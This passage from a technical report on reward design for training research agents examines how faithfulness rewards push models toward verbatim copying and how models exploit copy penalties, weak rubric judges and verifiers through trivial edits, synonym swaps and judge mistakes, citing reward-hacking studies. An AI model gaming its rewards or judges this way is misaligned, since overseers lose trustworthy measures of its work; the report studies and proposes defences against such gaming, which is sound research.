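The prompt removed most of the unchanged queries. The penalty removed nearly all the rest without improving the search results, and Wang and colleagues suggest that some of those queries were already the best available. The difference of 0.002 is too small to show that the penalty did harm. The paper gives the size of the penalty as p = 0.05 in the text but p = 0.02 in the table of results.

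An exact-match rule is easy to evade because changing a single character removes the whole penalty, so a rate of 99.8% changed queries could include many trivial edits. Even a small edit is somewhat risky for a query rewriter, since retrievers can be sensitive to phrasing. A research agent would risk much less by changing one word in a 20-word sentence, because the verifier would usually still mark the sentence as supported. The agent could avoid the penalty and keep nearly all the reward for copying.

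Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, use a similar rule. They subtract 0.5 from a score between 0 and 1 when the model returns the original sentence, unless the person who wrote the reference simplification also left it unchanged. This exception avoids penalizing the model when copying is the right answer. Simplification scores improved after training, but the main results do not include copying rates, so the effect of the penalty is unknown.

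A more thorough approach is to remove copied text before scoring. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, trained a model to describe a film scene, reason about it and then write a character's next line. One reward measured how much the description and reasoning helped a second model predict the correct line. The model could have earned this reward by writing its answer into the reasoning, so the researchers deleted reasoning sentences that copied the answer before calculating the reward. They also subtracted a penalty for the copying.

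These recent systems all address related tasks. Pham and colleagues' copy penalty applies directly to long answers written from sources, but they included it as a baseline rather than a recommended design.

### What the term costs

A penalty on overlap also lowers the reward for names, figures and fixed terms that the agent has to reproduce. The earlier example sentence about the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change has a copy share of 0.54 because of the treaty's name alone. If a reward applied the penalty to each sentence separately, a subtracted penalty with λ = 0.11 would lower this sentence's credit by about 0.06, while multiplying by 1 − c would remove more than half of it. A mild subtracted penalty is therefore safer when the measure counts required wording as copying.

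Kryściński and colleagues dealt with this partly outside the reward, by training their model, which could either copy a word from the article or generate one, to copy names, numbers and words outside its vocabulary. The novelty reward itself made no exception for these words. A designer of a reward for research agents could remove names, numbers and marked quotations before measuring overlap, although the software that identifies names will miss some.

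An agent can easily avoid the penalty by swapping synonyms, without rethinking the sentence. The light edit of the asthma sentence swapped four words, which is enough to avoid any penalty on matches of five or more words. By Kryściński and colleagues' measure, 12 of its 20 three-word sequences are new, so N is 0.60, about two-thirds of the real paraphrase's 0.88. Replacing every third word would score higher than the paraphrase.

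The verifier adds to this incentive because it accepts authored sentences more often the closer they stay to the source. Pham and colleagues' training verifier accepted the most similar third of authored sentences 16.6 percentage points more often than the least similar third. For a second verifier, not used in training, the difference was 15.9 points. Both differences are larger than the 11-point gap between copied and authored sentences that λ cancels in the example. A model that stops copying can therefore still gain a lot by staying as close to the source as the measure allows.

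Rewording can also introduce errors. Kryściński and colleagues include a sample article that begins with Boston prosecutors releasing a video of a shooting. The summaries from two earlier systems keep "prosecutors", but the summary from their own model says the police released the video. One example can't show how often this happens, but the novelty reward would increase if the change produced new word sequences.

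The worked example for λ shows how little the penalised reward reflects such errors. Two ten-sentence answers, one with eight copied sentences and the other with three, both score 0.85. At the support rates above, the first has an expected 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.62 unsupported sentences, and the second has 3 × 0.04 + 7 × 0.15 = 1.17. If the model moves from the first kind of answer to the second without getting better at writing supported sentences, the expected number of errors nearly doubles while the reward stays the same.

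## Can the degree of rewording be set directly?

Penalties and bonuses make copying less rewarding, but how much the model copies still depends on the outcome of training. A designer can also set the level directly, through the training data or through how the model selects words. Researchers developed these methods between 2019 and 2023 to control the abstractiveness of news summaries (how far they depart from the source's wording). Most of the summaries were only one to a few sentences long.

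### Masking and decoding

Song, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling the Amount of Verbatim Copying in Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to shorten the first sentence of a news article to a headline by guessing masked words in human-written headlines. Some masked words also appeared in the source sentence, and others were new. The researchers varied the proportion of each, expecting practice on source words to teach copying and practice on new words to teach rewording. The table shows the results on Gigaword, a large collection of news articles.

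| Share of new words in practice | Single words copied (%) | Four-word sequences copied (%) | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 20.3 | 14.5 |
| Low | 86.7 | 16.1 | 19.4 |
| Medium | 81.0 | 13.2 | 20.0 |
| High | 74.0 | 10.6 | 19.2 |

The mix clearly controls the degree of rewording, but only at the level of single words. Even the model trained only on source words rarely copied four in a row. It rearranged them, sometimes badly. From a sentence in which experts predicted that German economic growth would grind to a halt, it produced "german experts to grind to halt next year". Human raters also scored it slightly lower for truthfulness than a model trained on new words (2.79 compared with 2.87 on a five-point scale). Reusing a source's words therefore isn't as accurate as copying its sentences.

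Masking also needs a human-written reference, so it is a supervised training method. It has no mechanism to keep the degree of rewording from changing during any later reinforcement learning.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, left the trained model alone and changed decoding, the step that turns its word probabilities into text. They multiply the probability of a summary by a discount for every fragment f that it copies from the source:

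λ_h(|f|) = 2^(−|f|²/h²)

Here |f| is the fragment's length in words, and h is the length at which the discount reaches one half. Because the length is squared, long copied runs lower the probability far more than the same number of scattered words. With h = 4, a copied run of ten words multiplies the probability by 0.013, while ten separate copied words multiply it by 0.65.

The discounts for all fragments multiply to 2^(−Σ|f|²/h²), and Σ|f|² is the answer's density times its number of words. The constraint is thus a penalty on density that acts during writing instead of training. For the earlier sentence about the asthma trial, h = 4 gives these discounts:

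| | Σ\|f\|² | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 484 | 0.0000000008 |
| Reordered copy | 111 | 0.008 |
| Light edit | 68 | 0.05 |
| Paraphrase | 25 | 0.34 |

The decoder applies the discount word by word. Extending a copied run from l − 1 to l words multiplies the next word's probability by

λ_h(l) / λ_h(l − 1) = 2^(−(2l − 1)/h²)

With h = 4, this factor is 0.96 for the first copied word, 0.68 for the fifth and 0.44 for the tenth. The model therefore tends to depart from the source's wording where another word is nearly as likely. It would usually still finish the name of a treaty, because no other word is nearly as likely there. A reward that subtracts a flat penalty for overlap doesn't distinguish between these cases.

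Dreyer and colleagues tested the constraint on versions of the BART model trained on different sets of news summaries. They also inverted the discount to reward copying. For each setting, annotators judged whether one sentence from each of 600 summaries was factual, meaning consistent with the article. The abstractiveness score, MINT, runs from 0 to 100 and combines sequences of one to four words with the longest common subsequence.

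| | CNN/Daily Mail: MINT | CNN/Daily Mail: factual (%) | XSum: MINT | XSum: factual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rewarded (h = 2) | 9.7 | 94.8 | 74.5 | 51.7 |
| No constraint | 17.6 | 91.2 | 80.8 | 45.3 |
| Copying discounted (h = 4) | 43.5 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 43.7 |
| Copying discounted (h = 2) | 70.8 | 76.7 | 88.3 | 40.7 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, a moderate discount reduced density from 15.4 to 4.6, while ROUGE-L stayed about the same. Annotators comparing informativeness and coherence preferred the constrained summaries. The share of factual sentences fell by about 4 percentage points with the moderate discount. The stronger discount lowered it by 14.5 points, which suggests that the model ran out of ways to reword without introducing errors.

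How much factuality a model loses by rewording also depends on its training data. Using each model's trend line at a MINT score of 50, Dreyer and colleagues estimate that 84.4% of sentences are factual for CNN/Daily Mail but only 56.7% for XSum, a set of BBC articles whose reference summaries often contain details missing from the article. They found a smaller gap between two models trained on the same collection of multi-article summaries, one using only the first 500 words of each group of articles and the other using 800. With the shorter input, the reference summaries more often included facts missing from the input, and the model was less factual at equal abstractiveness, at 64.4% compared with 68.9%.

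### Comparing support at equal abstractiveness

If copying alone makes text more accurate, a new method can look better simply because it copies more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, built a test for this in five steps:

1. They measured the coverage (the share of words found in the source) of every human-written summary in the training data.
2. They sorted the summaries by coverage and split them into four groups.
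3. They trained one copy of BART on each group. These four control models differ in how much they copy, but none has any special means of improving accuracy.
4. Three annotators judged whether each model's summaries of 200 articles were supported.
5. They plotted support against coverage and connected the four points to form a trade-off curve.

The curve shows the support rate a designer can get just by choosing more extractive training data. A system's effective faithfulness is its own support rate minus the curve's value at the same coverage. On Gigaword, the four control models had coverage of 50%, 61%, 74% and 87%, and support rates of 71.8%, 79.5%, 86.7% and 89.2%, respectively.

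Ladhak and colleagues then tested two published methods for making summaries more accurate. Loss truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts least well. The DAE method trains only on the words that an automatic checker marks as consistent with the source. The control values in the table are linear interpolations between neighbouring control models.

| Gigaword | Coverage (%) | Supported (%) | Control at same coverage (%) | Difference |
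|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

Both published methods, loss truncation and DAE, beat the standard model by 3 to 4 points, but neither beat the control on Gigaword. On WikiHow, a set of how-to articles, loss truncation was again below the curve, while DAE was above it. Each rate is based on 200 summaries, so its standard error is roughly two points, and the small negative differences could be noise.

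Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the published gains came from copying, but the Gigaword results support a narrower claim, that loss truncation has no advantage over ordinary training on more extractive data. Loss truncation raised support by 3.8 points over the standard model. It also raised coverage by 3.4 points, which on the curve accounts for only about 0.6 points of that gain. The rest came from bringing the model up to the curve, since the standard model scored below it.

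The selector in the last row is Ladhak and colleagues' own method. It takes one summary from each control model, scores them with a verifier tuned on the human judgments, and picks the least extractive summary that passes a threshold. It copied less than the standard model and was at least as accurate. When the researchers replaced the verifier with the annotators' verdicts, support reached 98% at a coverage of 64%. So the four candidates nearly always included an accurate, well-reworded summary, and the difficulty was identifying it. The eight answers in a GRPO group may often include an accurate, well-reworded answer too, though a long answer has many more places for errors than a headline.

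Dreyer and colleagues found a similar reversal among older summarisers. On CNN/Daily Mail, a system that copied nearly everything had the highest share of factual sentences, 92.5% compared with BART's 91.2%. But BART led by 66.4 to 63.5 on a weighted average of factuality and MINT that gave factuality twice the weight. Because the weighting is a choice, this score is less informative than a comparison at equal abstractiveness.

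For a faithfulness reward, a rise in support therefore counts as progress only if copying has not also risen, or if the new support rate exceeds what the extra copying alone would produce. Pham and colleagues apply the same principle to long answers by measuring the authored error rate, the share of authored sentences that the passages do not support. A judge that is not used in training decides which sentences are unsupported. Since a model can lower this rate by leaving out risky sentences, they also count the supported authored sentences in each answer. Headlines hardly need this second measure because their length varies little.

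Effective faithfulness works less well as the reward itself. Subtracting the support expected at a given share of copied sentences ρ gives

R − (s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a))

GRPO removes the constant term s_a, which leaves R − ρ(s_c − s_a). This is the subtracted penalty from the previous section with its weight set to the support gap, so it would produce the same vacuous sentences and refusals.

### An entailment reward with an abstractive starting point

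Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained summarisers on a reward for support without causing a large rise in copying. They started with T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on XSum's human-written summaries. Reinforcement learning then used this reward:

reward = (1 − α) × log P(supported) + α × log(p_start / p_now)

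P(supported) is a verifier's probability that the article entails the summary. p_start is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives the summary, and p_now is the probability that the current model gives it. The last term is the KL penalty, measured here against the fine-tuned model. Roit and colleagues tried a weaker penalty (α = 0.1) and a stronger one (α = 0.2), and used more random sampling with the weaker one.

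| XSum | Fine-tuned model | Stronger KL penalty | Weaker KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, by the verifier (%) | 63.9 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
| Supported, by human raters (%) | 27.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Coverage (%) | 68.9 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
| Density | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Length (words) | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Covers the main point, by human raters (%) | 61.6 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Concise, by human raters (%) | 35.0 | 45.3 | 61.0 |

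With the weaker penalty, the share of summaries that human raters found supported doubled, while density hardly changed. Copying probably explains little of this increase. When Dreyer and colleagues pushed their XSum model much further towards copying, with MINT falling from 80.8 to 55.8, the share of factual sentences rose by only 8.4 points, compared with 29.3 here. The comparison is rough because the models and rating instructions differ. Part of the rise in coverage may even reflect greater accuracy, because an invented name is usually a word that the article doesn't contain.

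Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict from the verifier changed during training with the stronger penalty. Most of them changed because the model gave less information. In 27 it dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest, and in 13 it chose a vaguer phrase, such as saying astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of landed in Florida. Human raters liked the shorter summaries, but a one-sentence news summary has little room for detail, while a user of a research agent may need those details.

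Model size also mattered. Roit and colleagues compared three versions of T5. Under settings that worked for the two larger ones, the smallest, with 220 million parameters, cut its summaries to about half the length of the references. The verifier scored even the best model's summaries much higher than the human raters did. Most of the remaining errors were small additions, such as a job title that the article did not mention, and the verifier had accepted most of them.

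One likely reason copying stayed low is that the fine-tuned model rarely copied to begin with, since XSum's references share few long phrases with their articles. Reinforcement learning therefore had few copied summaries to reinforce, and the KL penalty kept the model near its starting level. On Reddit posts, where the fine-tuned model copied more, density stayed high, going from 3.9 to 4.1.

Pham and colleagues started with general instruction models in which nobody had first set a low level of copying, so their KL penalty only kept copying near its starting level. A developer could fine-tune a research agent on well-reworded answers before adding a faithfulness reward with a KL penalty, but Roit and colleagues' results on single sentences are weak evidence that this would work for long answers.

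### Control in cited answers

Hardly any work from 2025 or 2026 sets the degree of rewording in long answers with citations. In the closest experiment, which is older, Worledge and colleagues used prompts to set the degree of rewording. For the quoted version, they also generated each answer ten times and kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. On average, 82% of the words in the selected answers were inside quotation marks.

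Prompts are less reliable when the target is a number. Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Iterative Controllable Summarization with Large Language Models*, asked models for summaries that took 85%, 90% or 100% of their words from the source, with a tolerance of 5 points. GPT-4o failed to hit the target within 20 attempts for 39% of summaries, and Llama3-70B for 50%. Llama3-70B's failure rate fell to 0.2% when the prompt explained how to calculate the share and asked the model why its last attempt had failed. All the targets were high, so the experiment doesn't show whether models can hit a low one. *One Arrow, Many Targets* (2024) also lists this attribute as hard to control.

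*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) presents a newer decoding method. The model predicts each word twice, once with the source and once without it, and the method blends the two predictions. It gives the source more weight when the predictions diverge or when the model is unsure without it. On FaithDial, a set of conversations based on given facts, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored higher than with ordinary decoding on both word diversity (from 31.4 to 35.6) and a hallucination judge's rating of faithfulness (from 86.9 to 90.8). The other two measures of expressiveness hardly changed. In a research agent, the prediction made without the source may introduce claims from the model's memory that no citation supports.

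Other recent methods control copying for different purposes. *ParaPO* (2025) uses DPO to make a model prefer paraphrases to passages memorised from its training data, which is a different problem from copying a retrieved page. *When Copying Is Hard* (2026) trains models to reproduce source passages exactly, which could help an agent with marked quotations.

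## Can a judge be instructed to score support and ignore wording?

A judge follows written instructions, so a designer could tell it to disregard wording when deciding whether a source supports a claim. This would correct one fault of Pham and colleagues' verifiers, which preferred sentences close to the source's wording.

Copied sentences would still score higher, because they do contain fewer errors. Even a judge that agreed perfectly with RAGTruth's human annotators would give a copied sentence about 0.10 more credit on average than one in the agent's own words. To remove that advantage, the judge also has to score wording, as a separate question.

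### A rubric with separate questions

Some evaluations of research agents already score different aspects of a citation separately. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), for example, has judges give one score for relevance and another for factual support.

 

An illustrative rubric could add questions about wording and synthesis:

1. Support, for each sentence. Compare the sentence with the passages it cites. Give 1 if they entail all of it, 0.5 if they entail part of it and 0 otherwise. Do not change the score because the wording is similar or different.
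2. Own wording, for each sentence. Leave out cited quotations in quotation marks, names, figures and fixed terms. Give 0 if the rest follows a passage phrase by phrase, even with swapped or reordered words, and 1 otherwise.
3. Connection, for the whole answer. Give 1 if at least one sentence correctly explains how findings from different sources relate, and 0 otherwise.

An exact copy of the earlier sentence about the asthma trial gets 1 for support and 0 for own wording. The paraphrase, "In a year-long study of 412 people with mild asthma, severe attacks fell 31% with the new inhaler," gets 1 for own wording and probably 1 for support. A strict judge might give it only 0.5 for support, because "fell 31%" could describe a change over time, while the trial may have compared two groups of patients.

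Neither sentence earns the point for connection, but this one could: "The trial's 31% reduction is larger than the 12% in a later study, whose patients had more severe asthma."

The way the scores combine also matters. If the reward simply adds support and own wording, an invented claim in the agent's own words earns as much as an accurate copy. A safer rule gives the wording point only to supported sentences. Let w be the share of a sentence's credit that depends on wording. With the support rates that RAGTruth's annotators found, the expected credit is

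copied sentence: (1 − w) × 0.981

authored sentence: 0.878

The two are equal at w = 0.105, so a wording question worth slightly more than a tenth of the credit would remove the advantage of copying. This assumes the judge detects every copy. If it detects only half, w has to be about 0.21.

A small wording criterion could also be enough to discourage copying when the reward has many parts. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) follows DR Tulu in combining several rewards, with weights of 0.5 for the rubric, 0.2 each for citations and format, and 0.1 for searching. In the earlier example with DR Tulu's citation formula, copying ten claims instead of rewording them raised the citation reward from 0.94 to 1. With *DEEPRUBRIC*'s weights, that increase would add 0.012 to the combined reward, while failing a wording criterion that carried 5% of the rubric's weight would subtract 0.025.

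The connection question has a precedent in Shao and colleagues' evaluation of DR Tulu, which tested research agents on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. GPT-4.1 checked whether each report had at least one statement about how its sources relate. A report could pass with one such sentence and copy everything else, so this criterion can't replace the question about wording.

### How well judges follow such instructions

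It is uncertain how far a judge can ignore wording when told to. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested open-weight models that rate how relevant a passage is to a search query. The ratings depended strongly on whether the passage repeated the query's exact words, and they changed with the passage's length even when its meaning stayed the same. Rating relevance is a different task from checking support, but a claim that repeats its source gives the judge a similar cue. The models overrated passages less when they chose between relevant and irrelevant than when they used a graded scale, which is a reason to prefer yes-or-no questions.

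A judge's explanations may not reveal what influenced its verdicts. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers labelled one answer as new and the other as old, then swapped the labels. On one dataset this shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% in favour of the answer labelled new, but its explanations did not mention the labels.

General methods for reducing bias help only some judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared 20 combinations of model and method on a set of chat questions, and only two gave significant improvements after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the five judges, three preferred padded answers, one preferred shorter answers and one was nearly neutral.

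Adding more judges does not solve the problem either, according to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026). Judges disagree about which citations support their claims because each applies its own threshold, and a majority vote only averages these thresholds. The paper instead calibrates its measure on examples with known answers.

A designer could test whether wording affects a judge's support scores by collecting pairs of sentences that people have confirmed as fully supported, one copied and one reworded. If the average score differs between the two groups, wording has influenced it. A program can find long verbatim matches more reliably and with less compute than a judge can. The judge is more useful for detecting close paraphrase and deciding which expressions are fixed terms.

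### DR Tulu's evolving rubrics

A designer has to anticipate copying to write a criterion against it. Shao and colleagues wanted training to discover such faults, so DR Tulu's rubrics change as the model changes. The method works as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers search for sources on each question. A language model turns the results into initial criteria, which stay in use throughout training.
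2. At each training step, DR Tulu-8B produces eight rollouts for a question. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the searches and the final answer.
3. GPT-4.1 contrasts the eight rollouts and writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones describe a strength or a newly found fact that the existing criteria miss. Negative ones describe a fault.
4. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each final answer on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The weighted total becomes the rubric reward for GRPO.
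5. The method deletes any added criterion on which all eight answers scored the same. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the top five.

For an answer y to question x, with criteria r_k and weights w_k, the score is

S(x, y) = Σ w_k × judge(r_k, y) / Σ w_k, with only positive weights in the denominator

A negative criterion lowers the score when the judge finds the fault it describes. Suppose a rubric has two positive criteria with weight 1 and one negative criterion, "pastes retrieved text without quotation marks", with weight −1. A copied answer that meets both positive criteria scores (1 + 1 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A reworded answer that fully meets one positive criterion and half meets the other scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Without the negative criterion, the copied answer would score 1 and the reworded answer would still score 0.75.

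Building rubrics from search results makes them more specific. Shao and colleagues counted the criteria that state a particular fact the answer should contain, instead of just naming a topic. These made up 56% of the initial criteria and 52% of those added during training, compared with 22% of the criteria a model wrote without searching. Specific criteria are harder to satisfy with vague text. But a model can probably satisfy many of them by copying the passage that contains the fact, so the positive part of the rubric may reward copying too.

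Evolving rubrics raised the trained model's average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points compared with the initial criteria alone, and the gap grew during training. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the negative criteria from that of the positive ones.

### Do negative rubrics suppress copying?

Shao and colleagues write that negative rubrics can identify and suppress verbatim copying done to raise citation precision, but they demonstrate the rubrics on a different fault. They trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on one request, to write a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (answering with the help of retrieved documents). When some answers unexpectedly contained Python code, GPT-4.1 wrote negative criteria against irrelevant code, and fewer answers contained code as training continued.

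The comparison run had a single fixed criterion, that the answer should mention the first paper to propose the technique. An answer full of code could meet it, so almost any criterion about code would have been an improvement. The model also had no search tools in either run, so it had no retrieved text to copy.

Neither the main results nor the ablations of the full DR Tulu model include a copy rate. Citation precision rose during training, but better citing and more copying would both raise it. The claim about copying is therefore plausible but untested.

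There is also a practical obstacle. The judge's prompt contains the question, the answer and one criterion, but no retrieved text. Stray code is visible in the answer itself, whereas a copied sentence usually looks like any other well-written sentence. The judge could recognise a copy in a few cases:

- The criterion quotes the copied passage. GPT-4.1 could write such a criterion because it sees the search results, but the criterion would cover only that passage.
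- The answer contains leftovers from the source, such as "our results" or a reference to a figure.
- The judge remembers the source from its own training data.

Otherwise it has to guess, perhaps from a change in style, and may penalise well-written original sentences.

In one variant, Shao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B both to write the criteria and to judge the answers. Its context length was limited, so it saw only the final answers when writing criteria. No part of that rubric system could compare an answer with its sources. The trained model still gained 4.4 points over its fine-tuned starting point in 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 points with the GPT models. Most of the rubrics' benefit therefore seems not to depend on checking answers against sources. That benefit is useful in general, but it gives no reason to expect less copying.

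The judge's prompt may cause another problem. The judge must score how "appropriate" the answer is under the criterion, but the prompt doesn't explain what to do when the criterion describes a fault. A judge might give a high score to an answer that avoids the fault, and the negative weight would then penalize the better answer.

### Copying that every rollout shares

Even if the judge recognised every copy, the rule for deleting criteria would limit what a negative rubric could do. If all eight rollouts copy, they all receive the same score on the criterion, so the method deletes it as uninformative. GPT-4.1 is unlikely even to write the criterion in that case, because its instructions exclude criteria that apply equally to all the answers.

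Deleting the criterion doesn't change the current update, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and a penalty that every answer receives cancels out. But the criterion will also be missing later, when one answer paraphrases instead of copying and could have earned a higher reward for it. GPT-4.1 would then have to detect the difference and write the criterion again.

The method also deletes the criterion after it has worked, because the scores are equal again once none of the eight rollouts copies. The citation reward, when switched on, still favours copying, so copying can return without a penalty until GPT-4.1 detects it again.

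A copying criterion would often disappear because all eight rollouts in a group score the same. If each rollout independently copies with a probability of 95%, all eight copy in 66% of groups. At 99%, all eight copy in 92% of groups. Likewise, none copy in 66% of groups when the probability is 5%, and in 92% when it is 1%. A criterion can also disappear when the answers differ. If one rollout in eight copies, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no score is 0.33, and five criteria that divide the answers more evenly would replace it.

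Each question also has its own criteria, so a criterion against copying on one question does not penalize copying on the others. DR Tulu trained on about 9,000 questions for 4,000 steps, with 32 questions per step, so each question came up only about once every 280 steps. The model's behavior could have changed considerably in between.

A simple remedy would be to add a wording criterion to the initial set and show the judge the cited snippets when it scores that criterion. The criterion would then apply to every question from the start, and the method would never delete it. It would still have no effect on a group in which every rollout copies, so it would work only if the starting model sometimes uses its own words.

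### What happens when training exploits a rubric

A model trained against a judge will also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with rewards from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) that scored answers against rubrics. Three more capable models from different companies served as reference judges and did not affect training.

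Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong if all three reference judges rejected it.

| Training judge | Medical: agreement with reference judges before training (%) | Medical: new credits rejected (%) | Science: agreement with reference judges before training (%) | Science: new credits rejected (%) |
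|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 39, rising to 65 | 75.8 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 15 to 21 | 92.1 | 19 to 28 |

Agreement before training did little to predict how badly the weak judge would do. The weak judge agreed with the reference judges on 82.9% of medical criteria, yet by the end of training they rejected about two-thirds of its new credits. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept most of its improvement to the end.

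Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by type of mistake. In 36.0% of them, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or an answer that only matched the topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were almost the same for both.

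These proportions are a good reason to score support, wording and connection separately. A single criterion such as "accurately synthesises the sources in original language" combines three requirements, and a judge could easily credit a copied answer for its accuracy alone. A judge asked separate questions could still make other mistakes, such as accepting two adjacent findings as an explanation of how they relate.

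### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Better judging did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three reference judges compare the untrained model to the medical model trained with the strong judge. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

The trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. This result may be partly due to the instructions, under which judges without a rubric were to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. That standard is reasonable, but it favours the kind of answer the untrained model wrote.

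The most likely explanation is that the rubrics mainly reward including content. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% went to criteria that check correctness or forbid something. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational, and they trained each configuration only once.

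A ban on unmarked copying is one of the few criteria that forbid something. If it has little weight, a model can make up for the lost points by adding more facts, which it can copy. Mahmoud and colleagues did not study copying, and none of the criteria in their training data had a negative weight, so their experiments don't show how well negative criteria would work. The researchers suggest testing targeted ones next.

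### Repairing the rubric

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested criteria that target faults, with a more careful rule for replacing old ones. The method replaces a criterion only when every answer in the group gets full marks on it. If every answer scores low, the criterion stays, because the model may not yet have learned to meet it.

In the version that targets faults, an answer gets full marks when the fault is absent. A criterion against copying would therefore remain if every rollout copied, and it could take effect as soon as one rollout did not. If no rollout copied, all of them would get full marks and the method could still replace the criterion, so this version fixes only half of the problem with DR Tulu's deletion rule.

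Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts and scored the results from 0 to 100. The scores are averages over three types of video and four training runs.

| Rubric during training | Score |
|---|---|
| Fixed for each question | 71.98 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted to scripts | 70.37 |
| RARE, new criteria describe strengths | 73.96 |
| RARE, new criteria describe strengths and faults | 74.63 |
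| RARE, new criteria describe faults | 75.80 |

Targeting faults worked best, and human preferences also favored it. The scripts still met most of the replaced requirements. This is mildly reassuring about copying, although the script requirements had no citation reward working against them. Because scripts have no sources to copy, the experiment supports the general approach but not its use against copying. DR Tulu's method may have scored low partly because the task was different, since Shao and colleagues found that evolving rubrics helped a research agent.

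*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a rubric for weaknesses before training begins. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. A separate judge confirms that the fault is real and that it makes the answer substantially worse. Another model then revises the rubric, and the system accepts the revision only if the faulty answer loses points and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

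In one example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a criterion for that error.

Yang and colleagues tested RubricArmor's rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Scoring with them favored the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. Models trained with RubricArmor's rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 settings.

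The same procedure could test whether a research agent's rubric rewards copying. The attacking model would build an answer entirely from retrieved sentences, and the designer would check whether it got full marks. But the judge that confirms faults would need to see the sources, and its instructions would have to define unmarked copying as a serious fault. Otherwise it would probably approve the copied answer as accurate and well written, and the rubric would not be revised.

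## Would a verifier trained on paraphrases and near-miss claims remove the incentive?

Training a verifier on paraphrases and near-miss claims can't remove the incentive to copy, because copied sentences do contain fewer errors. It should make the verifier fairer to reworded claims, though, because the designer can choose examples in which wording gives no clue to the right answer. A designer using a prompted judge can only ask it to ignore wording.

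### Two errors that depend on wording

A verifier makes a false rejection when it marks a supported claim as unsupported, and new wording can cause this. *SEVA* (2026), which presents a verifier that also names the type of error it finds, includes an example. The claim was "The policy was implemented to reduce emissions", and the source described a new regulation that "was enacted with the goal of lowering greenhouse gas output". The correct label was "supported", but the verifier rejected the claim because "emissions" is broader than "greenhouse gas output". The objection has some basis, since emissions can include other pollutants, but a copy of the source's sentence would not have raised it.

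Shared words can cause the opposite error, a false acceptance. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the source sentence "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the claim "The doctor paid the actor." The claim reverses who paid whom but uses only words from the source, so a model that only checks for shared words will accept it.

Even an exact copy can be false if the agent cuts it short. Suppose a source says that researchers "found no evidence that the new inhaler reduced severe attacks over twelve months". An agent could copy only the last nine words. The resulting sentence would have a copy share of 1 and state the opposite of the finding.

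Both errors can widen the support gap. Wrongly rejecting reworded claims lowers the support rate of authored sentences (s_a), and wrongly accepting shortened copies raises the support rate of copied sentences (s_c).

### Examples that separate wording from support

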